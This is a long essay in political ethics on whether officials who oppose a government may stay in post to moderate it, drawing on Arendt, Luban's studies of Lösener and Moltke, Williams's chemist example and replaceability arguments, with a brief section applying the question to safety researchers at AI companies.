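# Serving a government one opposes: when staying to moderate is justified, and what it implies for safety researchers at AI companies

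## What the argument for staying claims

When officials conclude that the government they serve is doing serious wrong, some resign and others stay, saying that they are making the policy less bad than it would otherwise be. Ministry lawyers gave this defence in Nazi Germany, and cabinet members gave it in the first Trump administration, though the wrongs there were of a very different order. The problem belongs to political ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what people in public office may do and what they must refuse. The defence, "better me than someone worse", rests on six separate claims, some factual and some moral, all of which must be true for it to succeed.

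### The moderating insider

A moderating insider is someone who stays in an institution they think is doing serious wrong, in order to reduce that wrong from within. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), the legal philosopher David Luban calls such a person in government a "desk mitigator". He contrasts the term with "desk perpetrator", a German term for an official who sets crimes in motion by drafting and signing papers. The same person is often both, because an official who softens an evil policy while carrying it out is still carrying it out.

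From outside, several other people in a ministry look much like the moderating insider. One is the loyal official, who also argues with ministers. The British civil servants' guide *No! Minister* quotes at length a 1983 lecture in which Douglas Wass, a former head of the Treasury, described this official as someone who will risk unpopularity to change a minister's mind but, having failed, pursues the minister's objective with energy. The Armstrong Memorandum of 1985 required officials to carry out decisions "with precisely the same energy and good will" whether or not they agreed. Wass made an exception for unlawful or unconstitutional acts and great affronts to human values, which he said an official must oppose, if necessary by resigning. Otherwise, he thought, nobody should regard the civil service as an "in-built safeguard" against a radical government, which is what a moderating insider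 tries to be.

A loyal official must therefore obey or resign. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed this doctrine as the "ethic of neutrality", which Roberts sums up as a duty to carry out orders or, where conscience forbids it, to quit. Officials still invoke it. Personnel Today's *Resign if you disagree with UK stance on Gaza, FCDO staff told* describes the anger at Britain's Foreign Office when hundreds of staff raised objections with the foreign secretary and two senior officials gave them the same choice.

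A secret saboteur also stays, but pretends to carry out the policy while preventing it, for example by losing files or misdirecting instructions. A moderating insider uses powers that the post actually confers, such as drafting, advising and exercising discretion. The distinction is not sharp. The Institute for Government's explanation of the British civil service code includes under "objectivity" a duty not to obstruct policies once ministers have decided. A contributor to Policy Exchange's *Government Lawyers the Civil Service Code and the Rule of Law*, who had resigned from government on principle, agrees, even for policies that are lawful at home but may breach international law. An official may resign over such a policy, the contributor argues, but may not stay in post and decline to implement it. On this strict view, anything moderating insiders do to weaken a policy after the decision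 is already sabotage, and that covers much of what they do.

Whistleblowers disclose hidden wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, a court or a newspaper. Insiders who stay to moderate usually keep the secret, because staying in their posts requires it. People who resign in protest publicly give disagreement as their reason, and they need not reveal anything new. Stephen Walker, head of the State Department's Croatia desk, resigned this way in August 1993, accusing the Clinton administration of ignoring genocide against Bosnian Muslims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Memoirs From a Veteran of the Foreign Policy Wars* (1993). Such resignations have become more common. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, puts the number of principled resignations in the first Trump administration at more than one hundred.

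The careerist is the hardest to tell apart from the moderating insider, because both give the same justification for staying. The Nation lists ordinary reasons why officials go along with dubious policies, among them job security, worry about future employment and the wish to be a team player. None of these makes a good public defence, so the careerist claims to be moderating the policy instead. An official can also have both motives. Luban imagines one who, when asked by telephone to draft a law, feels both the hope of softening it and the thrill of being asked. The careerist and the moderating insider differ in their conduct. Luban holds that only continual attempts to do some good, or to prevent some concrete evil, can justify staying, and that an official who has stopped trying cannot use this excuse.

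### The courses open to an insider

In the 1993 article, a former member of Lyndon Johnson's National Security Council staff, who served as the Vietnam War escalated, remembered being torn between resigning and speaking out, resigning quietly, and staying to prevent worse things from happening. Staying can take three forms, so there are five options in all.

An insider can stay and wait silently for a better moment, stay and argue, or stay and obstruct. Paul Kattenburg, the State Department's Vietnam expert, argued until his superiors moved him to a consular post in Guyana. An insider can also leave, and the usual course in Washington was to do so quietly. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, had opposed the war inside the Johnson administration, but he kept the full extent of his dissent to himself when he left in 1966, whereas Walker made his objections public when he left.

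The economist Albert Hirschman described the basic choice as "exit" or "voice". These terms don't fully describe insiders who stay to moderate, since people outside often can't hear their objections. Mary B. Anderson's *To Work, or Not to Work, in "Tainted" Circumstances*, which discusses aid workers in corrupt or violent settings, proposes "engagement" as a further option, in which someone enters or stays and argues quietly, off the record, for change from within. An insider can also combine voice with a threat of exit. After the White House announced lie-detector tests for officials with access to secrets, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, told reporters that he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him. According to Brown University's account, the White House quickly backed down. The account also includes the complaint that Shultz made no such threat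 over the sale of arms to Iran, which he also opposed and which mattered much more.

### The six premises

The argument for staying can now be set out in the first person, as the insider would put it.

1. Room: my post lets me make the policy less bad.
2. Replacement: my successor would use the post worse.
3. Balance: what I prevent outweighs what my work and presence add.
4. Judgement: I will notice when the first three stop being true, and then I will leave.
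5. Permission: I may take part on these terms.
6. Alternatives: nothing I could do outside would achieve more.

Therefore I may stay.

Room is how far an insider can object to, delay or soften a policy before losing the post. Luban calls it *Spielraum*, a German word he uses in the engineering sense of tolerance, the play between the parts of a machine. Some posts have none. Luban mentions a government tax lawyer who immediately lost her job when she objected that it was illegal to let religious universities discriminate by race and keep their tax exemption, as the Reagan administration wanted.

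The first premise people offer for staying is that a replacement would be worse. Mark Esper, Donald Trump's defence secretary, recalled in his memoir that "Who would replace me?" weighed heavily with him, since Trump could have installed a loyalist as acting secretary. When British civil servants faced work on a bill that would break international law, the Institute for Government's *Crossing the line* said they would be considering the same worry, "perhaps above all". Outsiders make the argument too. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2017) argued for keeping Rex Tillerson as secretary of state because he had moderated some of Trump's worst instincts and his successor could be worse. These are separate premises, since Tillerson could have moderated Trump even if a successor would have been no worse.

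Balance also counts the harm an insider does by staying. Most of the insider's ordinary work may simply help the policy along. Luban also worries that an official who carries on as usual makes the work look normal to colleagues. The official's presence can reassure the public as well. The Constitutionalist's *To Mitigate or to Resign?* (2021) says that Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the coronavirus, would have lost her power to restrain the president if she had spoken plainly, but that her participation made policies look scientific that she later said might have killed hundreds of thousands of people. The article calls the dilemma difficult and concludes that she should have resigned.

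The argument for staying assumes that insiders will keep the judgement to know when to leave. *The Foreign Service Journal* (2022) reports the ethicist J. Patrick Dobel's view that conflicted officials should remain for as long as they can still correct what they believe to be wrong. That is sensible advice for anyone who can tell when they have reached that limit, but Luban lists among the moral risks of staying that an official's surroundings wear this ability down.

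Permission is the only premise that good results cannot establish, and people doubt it for two different reasons. Some hold that certain acts are forbidden whatever they achieve. Others accept the acts but question the insider's standing, because an unelected official who tempers an elected government's policy is overriding somebody's vote. Alexandra Hall Hall, a diplomat who left the British foreign service over the government's statements on Brexit and wrote *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), asked herself whether her first duty was to the government of the day or to some broader public good, and who was entitled to define that good.

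Considering alternatives means comparing staying with the best use of leaving. Resignation might inspire others to resign, or free the insider to speak. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) was written after at least six American prosecutors had resigned over political interference in a case about a killing by an immigration agent. It grants that a resignation can be a useful signal, but calls every principled resignation "an adverse selection" because good people leave while bad people stay.

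Other writers divide the question differently. Luban gives four reasons for quitting: the official can do no good, a protest would do some, staying corrupts judgement, and staying contributes to the moral breakdown of colleagues. These correspond to room, alternatives, judgement and part of balance. Shannon Prince's *Response*, a reply to Luban, sets three conditions for working with evil to do good: the reason must be urgent enough, the work must not lead one to confuse mitigating evil with perpetrating a moderate amount of it, and one must not believe that a regime's good acts cancel its bad ones. The third condition is a warning about balance, since the wrongs remain just as wrong even when the good an insider does outweighs them.

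### How one false premise is enough

Hanne Vik is an invented official whose government has begun to lock up asylum seekers in remote camps, which she thinks is a grave injustice. Her office decides 1,000 cases a year. She exempts 300 people on medical grounds and signs detention orders for the other 700. Her deputy, who would succeed her, would exempt only 100 and order the detention of 900, but he is slow, and 50 of his orders would never go out. He would therefore send 850 people a year to the camps, so by staying she spares 150. She probably thinks she spares 300, but some of those people would have escaped detention anyway. If she would also notice any change in these facts, may rightly do such work, and could achieve nothing better outside government, the argument for staying succeeds. We can test it by changing one of these assumptions at a time.

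The minister starts reviewing exemptions and strikes out every one, whoever grants it. Vik has no room, and spares nobody.

The deputy turns out to share her views and would exempt the same 300 people. Her work is as merciful as before, but the asylum seekers would be no worse off if she left, so the claim that her replacement would treat them worse is false.

The deputy is harsh but so disorganised that 250 of his 900 orders would never go out. Under him 650 people would be detained, 50 fewer than under Vik. She still softens the policy by exempting people case by case, but her competence now leads to more detentions than her exemptions prevent.

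Ministry circulars narrow the medical grounds for exemption a little every few months. After two years Vik exempts 100 people, the same number her deputy would, but still thinks of herself as the official who exempts 300. Her arithmetic was right when she decided to stay, but she later failed to see that it was time to leave.

Staying can be impermissible even if none of the original numbers change. Vik signs the orders that send seven hundred people a year to the camps, and she believes that none of them should go. If nobody may sign such an order, the 150 do not make it permissible for her to sign one.

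Finally, a court is hearing a challenge to the whole scheme and needs a witness who has run the office. Serving officials are not allowed to testify, so Vik would have to resign first. If her evidence would probably close the camps, staying to spare 150 people a year is the worse choice, even though she would still run the office better than her deputy.

A false premise does not prove that Vik must resign, because she may have other reasons to stay, such as children to feed or a promise to keep. Those are different defences, and she would have to argue for them separately. Some of the premises are also much harder to check than others. Vik can see whether the minister strikes out her exemptions, but replacement, balance and alternatives all depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had she left or never served, which she cannot observe.

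### Why the comparison extends to AI researchers

People at AI companies now rely on the replacement premise too, with a rival company in the successor's place. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two colleagues still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of his claims, including the belief that AI could cause human extinction. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon says people who believe this carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

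The labels should be applied as carefully at an AI company as in a ministry. The headline over Mills's *Scoop* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which makes him a protest resigner. It is also uncertain whether Hubinger counts as a moderating insider. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe, but also that he believed it was trying its best. A person can hold both views without thinking that their employer is doing serious wrong.

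## The lesser evil in Nazi Germany: Arendt's objection and two officials who stayed

After the war, German officials who had served Hitler often said that they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse things from happening, and that people who withdrew into private life had thought only of their own souls. Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political philosopher who had fled the Nazis, answered them in a 1964 essay, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (republished 2023). She makes several claims, which count against different premises of the argument for staying.

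### Arendt's case for going home

Arendt's best-known argument is that obedience in politics is really support. She argues that adults, unlike children, consent to a government when they do what it tells them, because no leader can carry anything out unless other people do the work. An official who detests a decree but drafts it anyway has therefore supported it, and we should ask him why. If he stays to moderate the government, he has to weigh whatever he prevents against the work he does for it as long as he keeps the post.

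She also thought that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". If she is right, the judgement premise fails, because an official who means to leave once staying does more harm than good will not notice when that happens.

Arendt's claim about conditioning differs from this because it concerns what governments do. She held that totalitarian regimes deliberately use lesser evils to accustom officials, and everyone else, to evil as such. The Nazis introduced their anti-Jewish measures gradually, and people accepted each one on the ground that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until the regime was exterminating the Jews and nothing worse was possible. Even an official who remembers that every step was evil may go along, because he compares each measure with the harsher alternative and never with the point where he started.

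Finally, she asks readers to imagine what would happen to such a government if enough people refused their support, even without active resistance. She calls such refusal an effective weapon. Luban paraphrases her more boldly, saying that the regime would have collapsed if all the self-described opponents of Nazism had stayed home in the early months. Both versions are about many people acting together, so neither shows what one official's resignation would achieve. Luban replies to her that very few people will stay home.

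However, Arendt's case does not depend entirely on results. She accepted that people without any power have a valid excuse for taking no responsibility for public affairs. She thought that those who refused to take part did not expect to improve the world, but had decided that they could not live with themselves after doing certain things. This objection concerns whether taking part is permissible, so showing that an official saved lives by staying would not answer it.

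Arendt partly accepted the defense that somebody else would have done the job. Anyone describing how a bureaucracy works must treat each official as an expendable cog, and from that viewpoint the defendants in the post-war trials were right. A court, however, tries a person, and asks why he became a cog or remained one. She also allowed that staying might have made political sense if insiders had overthrown Hitler, or at least tried to, in the very early stages. But most of those who used the argument for staying were civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime could not do without their expertise.

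### Lösener and the definition of a Jew

Arendt's claim about forgetting and self-deception is empirical, so Luban tested it on two lawyers who stayed and who could both claim to have saved lives. Bernhard Lösener, the less appealing of the two, joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and became the Interior Ministry's specialist on anti-Jewish law. He later said he had joined despite the party's antisemitism, but in 1931 he gave a public speech on "Races and the Jewish Question" and boasted that it had brought most of his 450 listeners into the party. The historian Cornelia Essner believes the speech got him the ministry job.

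Late on 13 September 1935 Lösener's superior telephoned and told him to fly to Nuremberg the next morning, because Hitler wanted to announce new race laws at the party rally and nobody had drafted them. Over two days, by Lösener's account, a small team wrote four versions of varying severity, and Hitler chose the mildest. Historians dispute how improvised the drafting was, and nobody has found the four versions. The laws reduced Jews to second-class subjects of the state and made sexual relations between Jews and other Germans a crime.

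Lösener fought to limit persecution to "full Jews". A 1933 law had expelled anyone with one Jewish grandparent from the civil service, and party radicals now wanted the new laws to cover anyone with a single Jewish great-grandparent. The decree of November 1935 covered people with at least three Jewish grandparents, as well as half-Jews who practised Judaism. Lösener estimated that exempting the other half-Jews protected 100,000 people. In 1939 he kept some mixed families out of the ghettos by arguing that it would be wrong to confine the non-Jewish spouse and the children. He said he later persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt Jews in mixed marriages from deportation to the death camps, which he estimated saved 20,000 lives.

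Lösener had a lot of freedom to act inside the ministry but little outside it. Several colleagues disliked the party, and the minister neither helped nor hindered him. But the ministry had no control over the SS and no say over Jews outside Germany, and Hitler could easily undo its work. Within weeks of the Nuremberg rally, Hitler orally cancelled a paragraph Lösener had fought for, which would have struck down the "Aryans only" rules of private clubs. Lösener testified that anyone who spoke to Hitler of pity or human dignity had lost from the beginning, so he talked about practical drawbacks, such as turning every family with a Jewish relative against the regime.

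Lösener made his worst compromise after the mass murder had begun, when he drafted a letter for his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, recommending that the state sterilise all half-Jews. He later defended it as the only way to save them from death, and said that he and Stuckart had first made sure that sterilisation on that scale was technically impossible. Even if we believe him, this is very close to what Arendt meant by conditioning. Within a few years, the lesser evil had gone from a 1935 law that left half-Jews alone to a proposal to sterilise them all, and Lösener still regarded himself as their protector.

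### How many people did he save?

Nearly everything known about Lösener's motives comes from Lösener himself, who wrote a memoir in 1950 and testified at the Nuremberg trial in which Stuckart was convicted of war crimes. Luban accepts the outline of the story, including the repeated battles to protect half-Jews, but gives good reasons to distrust the totals.

Lösener counted people listed in race registers and census tables, but an exemption on paper did not guarantee survival, since the SS ignored the ministry's law when it liked. Luban uses an estimate that about 20,000 Jews survived inside Germany, many of them by hiding. Lösener's figure for mixed marriages alone would account for all of them. He also assumed that his own advocacy had secured the exemption, although Himmler may have had other reasons for it and other people may have lobbied him.

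Luban also doubts that the protection would have lasted. If Germany had won the war, or kept fighting, the regime would probably have turned on the half-Jews soon. Lösener could hardly have known in 1935 that a military defeat would make his delays permanent, so a good outcome does not show that he judged well in staying.

Lösener was sure that a party zealot would have replaced him and brought "untold misfortune" to countless people. But Stuckart, whom Lösener describes as an ally, would have chosen the successor. If Stuckart really was an ally, he might well have appointed another moderate, in which case Lösener's staying made less difference than Lösener thought. If Stuckart would have picked a zealot, Lösener had less support than he claimed.

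The evidence on Stuckart points towards the second possibility. *Definition, Ausgrenzung, Entrechtung und Deportation der Juden*, Jasch's German study of Stuckart's career, describes him as using both church policy and Jewish policy to prove his loyalty by being especially radical. In January 1935 Stuckart denounced dissident Protestant theologians to Hitler's chancellery and sent in draft laws to bring their church under state control. Within weeks he had softened the drafts, apparently to avoid isolating himself. He joined the SS in 1936. A superior like that may protect a moderate subordinate as long as the subordinate's moderation doesn't harm his own standing.

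Lösener's accounts also leave out most of his work. He held the post for about ten years and fought the battles he describes only intermittently. He also helped write the decrees that put the laws into effect and published an official commentary on them. Like the imaginary official Hanne Vik, who counted the people she exempted but overlooked what her competence added to the government's work, he listed his rescues and said little about the rest of what he did.

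Shortly before Christmas 1941 he learned that Germans had massacred deported German Jews near Riga, and he asked for a transfer. He didn't start his new job until fifteen months later, and in the meantime he continued to handle the Jewish desk's most urgent business. In 1944 he sheltered a couple on the run after the attempt to kill Hitler, and the Gestapo imprisoned him. According to an archive description on Oorlogsbronnen.nl, a Dutch portal for wartime sources, he came through denazification unscathed and returned to government work.

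### Moltke and the laws of war

Count Helmuth James von Moltke never joined the party and shared none of its aims. Before the war he practised law in Berlin and helped Jews to emigrate. In *Helmuth James Graf von Moltke als Völkerrechtler* (1987), the historian Ger van Roon cites a colleague's recollection that soon after Hitler took power Moltke refused to serve the regime in any form, even as an opponent inside the state. When war began in 1939, the authorities conscripted him as an adviser on international law to the armed forces' high command, in a section attached to the Abwehr, the military intelligence service. Luban treats both men as having stayed voluntarily, but a wartime conscript could not simply resign, so Moltke's case is an awkward test of the choice between staying and quitting.

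Moltke's section could only advise the army, which cared little for international law and, he complained, usually asked too late. He and his colleagues therefore looked for arguments that would appeal to people indifferent to justice. To get captured Free French soldiers treated as prisoners of war, he obtained a statement from the Foreign Ministry that Britain might otherwise retaliate against captured Germans. To counter the Nazi leadership's story that the Soviets shot all their prisoners, he circulated reports of Soviet camps that held Germans alive. When letters from those prisoners arrived through the Red Cross, the section forwarded them to the families instead of sending them to the SS security office for destruction. Legal argument was little help against the shooting of hostages, because most textbooks allowed armies to take hostages. In 1943 Moltke toured the occupied countries,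 telling commanders that the shootings produced more sabotage and urging them to evade Hitler's orders.

He reported the results in letters to his wife, Freya. In November 1939 he opposed a measure on economic warfare, alone against twenty-five others, went to his chief for backing, and won. The next March Hitler issued an order, probably on the shooting of French prisoners, that adopted Moltke's conclusion and reasoning. In 1941 Moltke helped stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for each German soldier killed. After a trip in June 1943 he estimated that he had won freedom for more than a thousand people, provided everyone kept their promises. Van Roon concludes that he certainly saved thousands of people from more than ten countries.

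Moltke's figures are more trustworthy than Lösener's because he wrote them down at the time, for a reader he had no need to impress, and also recorded his many defeats. In September 1941 the head of the Abwehr signed a protest Moltke had prepared against the treatment of Soviet prisoners, and the chief of the high command answered with sarcastic notes in the margin. The following year Moltke shamed his superior into opposing Hitler's order to kill captured commandos, but the order stood.

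Moltke's most dramatic victory was also short-lived. A decree from Lösener's ministry was to strip German Jews abroad of their citizenship, including those whom the state had deported. Every minister had approved it, but in early November 1941 Moltke attacked it in front of twenty-four other officials and halted it. The government issued it less than three weeks later, on 25 November. As Luban notes, Moltke swayed his superiors both on this decree and on the commando order, but the policy went ahead both times.

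Few officials anywhere have had as much room to act as Moltke. He had a famous military surname, access to uncensored news and a sympathetic chief. The Abwehr was a rival of the SS and kept its own personnel files, which made its staff harder to investigate. Luban observes that Moltke gained more room to act by using what he had. Each time he took a lone objection to a superior and won, colleagues learned that he could get a hearing. Moltke thought that when one man took a stand, a surprising number of others would follow, and Luban links this to experiments by the psychologist Serge Moscovici on how a consistent minority can shift a group. In the committee fights Moltke described, however, he failed to shift the group and went over its head instead.

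He spent his evenings planning for a Germany without Hitler as part of the clandestine group now known as the Kreisau Circle. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning someone about an informer, and later uncovered the group. The regime executed him a year after his arrest.

### Four reasons to quit

Luban then holds his four reasons for quitting against the two lives, and thinks that none applied.

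Both men did some good by staying, even allowing generously for exaggeration and delay. Moltke, whose job was to urge compliance with the law, also did little harm, which makes him a much stronger example.

Luban sees nothing in the historical record to suggest that either man's resignation would have inspired others. That is plausible, because few Germans had heard of either lawyer and the country had no free press, though neither man tested it.

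Luban also holds that both men kept their principles and judgement, but his reading of Lösener seems too kind. Lösener did recoil at mass murder, so he kept some of his principles. But he had drafted the sterilisation letter, and after the war he still believed that the Nuremberg Laws had given Jews a measure of security, which Luban himself calls self-deception. Moltke constantly worried that he was being corrupted. In October 1941 he wrote to Freya of the "terrible feeling that I have let myself be corrupted", because he met each atrocity by thinking about a possible reaction instead of acting. An official who can still write that has probably kept his judgement, but there is no such letter from Lösener.

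Luban thinks Arendt cared most about the remaining reason, the harm an official's presence does to the morals of colleagues. He answers that the concrete good outweighed this harm, but he has no way of measuring it, and he reports a case that shows it was real. Friedrich Reck, a conservative diarist who loathed the Nazis and died in Dachau, condemned Moltke and the officers who tried to kill Hitler as men who had given cover to the regime's crimes for years. Reck almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's work. If an enemy of Hitler could take Moltke for a supporter, Germans with weaker convictions could have done the same and felt reassured.

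Luban uses the two lives to identify conditions under which staying can succeed. He suspects that the continual effort he demands of anyone who stays also keeps their judgement firm, because someone who objects aloud has to rehearse the reasons for objecting and will find it embarrassing to back down later. Moltke fits this better than Lösener, who censored himself and drifted further. The official also needs allies, or at least silent sympathisers, because one person alone cannot create room to act. Without them, Luban says, Arendt is right and the official should leave.

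Whether an official has allies is the hardest of these to check from inside. Lösener thought Stuckart was one. When Lösener asked to leave after the Riga massacre, Stuckart pointed out that the killings were ordered at the highest level, and complained that Lösener's fixation on the Nuremberg Laws had kept them from achieving more.

### From the Third Reich to milder governments

Luban deliberately chose an extreme case. He reasons that if officials could do good even under Hitler, Arendt must be wrong about less repressive governments, where officials have more room to act. He states this firmly at one point and more cautiously at another. In a footnote he concedes that it may not follow, giving the example of the American tax lawyer who lost her job as soon as she objected.

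That footnote deserves more weight than he gives it. An official's room to act depends on the post as well as the regime. The disorder of the Nazi state partly protected these two men, because ministries, party offices and the SS fought one another and an official could shelter behind one of them. A milder government with a single chain of command might leave less room, even though it punishes objections with dismissal rather than death.

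The other premises carry over even less easily. Under Hitler a public resignation could achieve almost nothing, so there was little reason to resign. Where there are courts, newspapers and elections, an official who resigns can testify, publish or campaign, so a protest may do some good. Luban thought it would have done none in either of his cases. The balance between the good an official does by staying and the wrong he takes part in also changes. When a government is killing people, even a small exemption can save a life, which can justify a great deal of unpleasant work. A small exemption from a less terrible policy does less good, although the official's part in the wrong is also smaller.

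Judgement may even be less reliable in milder conditions. In a review of Luban for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Professor Roiphe argues that the analysis must account for the degree of evil and illegality, and that people find excuses more easily when the stakes are lower. Moltke could not mistake what he was dealing with, but an official who helps with a merely unjust policy can go on for years without encountering anything as plain as the news from Riga.

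Arendt wrote that most of what she said applied to totalitarian governments, which demanded acceptance of their principles in every public job, and not to ordinary dictatorships, whose crimes were still recognisable as exceptions. Evidence that moderation can work under milder governments would therefore not refute most of her essay. The evidence from Nazi Germany counts more against it, because Moltke held a post in the regime, kept his conscience and saved lives.

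One such case is enough to refute the claim that staying always corrupts or always fails, but it is little evidence of how often staying succeeds. Luban acknowledges that his two men are unrepresentative, and he picked them because each had a plausible claim to have achieved something. His comparison leaves out officials who stayed with the same intentions and changed nothing, and he thinks a survey that included them would be impossible.

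Erica Newland, a lawyer in the US Justice Department during Trump's first term, knew about Lösener and saw him as a warning. Luban quotes her as reflecting that if she stayed, she would be the kind of official who pushed for exemptions in the Nuremberg Laws and felt that the exemptions justified having worked for the regime from the beginning.

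## "If I leave, someone worse will take my place"

Lösener was sure that a zealot would have replaced him, but such claims are hard to check, as Luban's doubts about Stuckart show. Philosophers have usually assumed for the sake of argument that the claim is true and asked what would follow, and their standard example is an imaginary chemist.

### George the chemist

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams criticizes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall. One of his two examples is about George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare.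 George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the laboratory will not go away if George refuses, and that the job would go to a man without George's scruples, who would push the research along faster.

On a utilitarian view, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted this was right and was certain it wasn't obviously right. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he lets his rival do as for what he does himself. Williams thought each of us is especially responsible for our own actions. He also thought people build their lives around their deepest commitments, and that expecting George to give his up because a rival's plans change which choice has the best outcome is an attack on his integrity. By integrity he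 meant living by one's own convictions, not just being honest.

Williams accepted that taking part in a wrong may sometimes be right. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can shoot one of twenty captives, in which case the other nineteen go free, or refuse and watch a soldier shoot them all. Williams said that the utilitarian, who would have Jim shoot, is "probably right in this case", and objected only that utilitarians reach that answer too easily. Jim would save nineteen people immediately with a single act, whereas George would spend years on work he abhors and only delay a weapon somewhat. Most government posts are more like George's, though an official may also face a decision like Jim's.

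A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, can reply that other people bear the consequences of George's integrity. If the rival finishes a weapon sooner, the people killed by it gain nothing from George's refusal. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill concedes the case of George to Williams for the sake of argument, but points out that some commitments rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may recoil from working for an oil company because people who work there usually harm the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, integrity requires her to revise the commitment. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Marx's research.

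This argument works against George if he opposes the laboratory because he wants fewer such weapons in the world, but not if he is committed to not making them himself. Arendt's refusers were closer to the second case, since they did not expect to improve the world by staying out. In both cases, the dispute is about whether George may take the job, which is the permission premise. Williams stipulated that the replacement premise is true and had an older chemist vouch for it, but an official has no such assurance.

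### Two tests of "someone else will do it"

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, observed that most people don't take the argument "if I don't, someone else will" very seriously, but that it is very hard to refute if only consequences count. He separated it from similar arguments, above all the claim that one person's share is too small to matter. If a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls, the village goes hungry. Yet every bandit can say that he did no perceptible harm, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover answers that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, whether or not anyone can perceive it.

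Even a tiny contribution to a harm counts, which answers the clerk who says that his signature is one among thousands. It doesn't answer the moderating insider, who can accept this and say that someone else would have done the same harm anyway. To reject the insider's argument on consequentialist grounds, one has to find some further effect of refusing. Glover suggests that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". This effect is real but hard to measure, and it depends on other people hearing of the refusal. It should be counted, but it may be too small to change the answer.

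MacAskill, writing for graduates who want to do good, argues that they overrate jobs in charities. Sophie, his example, could work for a charity as a doctor and save ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more. The same reasoning makes harmful jobs look less bad. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she harms the climate only to the extent that her work does more damage than that of the engineer the company would have hired instead.

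He limits the argument. If the insider does no more harm than the successor, and to the same people, nobody is worse off. But a different person in the post often harms different people, and MacAskill then requires the harm to be a foreseen but unintended side effect. If the worker does at least as much harm as the successor, the good that comes of it must also be much greater than the harm. An official like Hanne Vik would struggle to meet this test. Some of the people she sends to the camps would have escaped under her slower deputy. She may wish that nobody were detained, but detention is the purpose of a detention order, not a side effect.

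MacAskill also refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a concentration camp guard. But he admires Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. So the work itself matters more to MacAskill than how evil the employer is.

Comparing oneself with a single successor may be too simple. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the successor leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on down a chain. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he and MacAskill founded, later retreated from its early claims. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that nobody should be confident that a job makes little difference without a much more detailed analysis, of the kind the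 charity had done for doctors. It also says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. If the government would struggle to find anyone as competent as a skilled official, that official might hamper the policy more by leaving than they soften it by staying.

### Working out the difference

Suppose that a zealot in the post would cause 100 units of harm a year, an ordinary successor 70, and the moderator 60. She pictures the zealot and credits herself with preventing 40. If the chance of a zealot is only 20 percent, the expected harm once she leaves is

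(0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 70) = 76.

By staying she prevents 16 units, less than half of what she imagines.

The 16 is an average of two outcomes. Four times in five her staying prevents 10 units, and once in five it prevents 40. She might reasonably give the bad case extra weight if the harm could never be undone, as when a government is killing people. But then she is staying to guard against being replaced by a zealot, and she should admit that this probably wouldn't happen.

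Raising the chance of a zealot by ten percentage points adds only 3 units to the benefit of staying, though she is likely to worry about that chance most. The harm an ordinary successor would do matters more, because he is the more likely replacement. If he would cause 55 units instead of 70, the expected harm after she leaves falls to 64, and she prevents only 4 by staying. If the chance of a zealot were also below about 11 percent, her staying would make things worse. Her estimate of her own harm matters most of all, since each unit she overlooks reduces the benefit by one, and the benefit disappears if she actually causes 76.

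Todd's chain changes the figure again. Suppose the zealot currently runs another office, where he causes 50 units of harm and his successor would cause 40. Promoting him would then reduce the harm in that office by 10 units, so the benefit of her staying falls from 16 to 14. If his successor would be even worse than he is, the benefit rises instead.

The benefit of staying also depends on how long she can stay. If the minister is going to dismiss her in two years anyway, she prevents an expected 32 units in total, and then the same successor takes over. She may also be able to influence who replaces her, by training a decent deputy or by leaving when the minister has no zealot available.

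### Schlegelberger and the worse man who came

Franz Schlegelberger's successor as head of the German justice ministry was worse than he was. Schlegelberger had been state secretary, the senior official, there since 1931, and was acting minister from January 1941 until August 1942. At his trial in Nuremberg in 1947, he said that Heinrich Himmler's police had been trying to take over the work of the courts, and that a worse man would have replaced him if he had resigned.

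The judges accepted both points. Military Tribunal III's *Opinion and Judgment* finds "much truth" in the prediction, because under the next minister, Otto Thierack, the police did take over and murdered untold thousands of Jews and political prisoners. Thierack's appointment also made things worse at the People's Court, which tried political cases. Roland Freisler succeeded him as its president and made it notorious for its death sentences.

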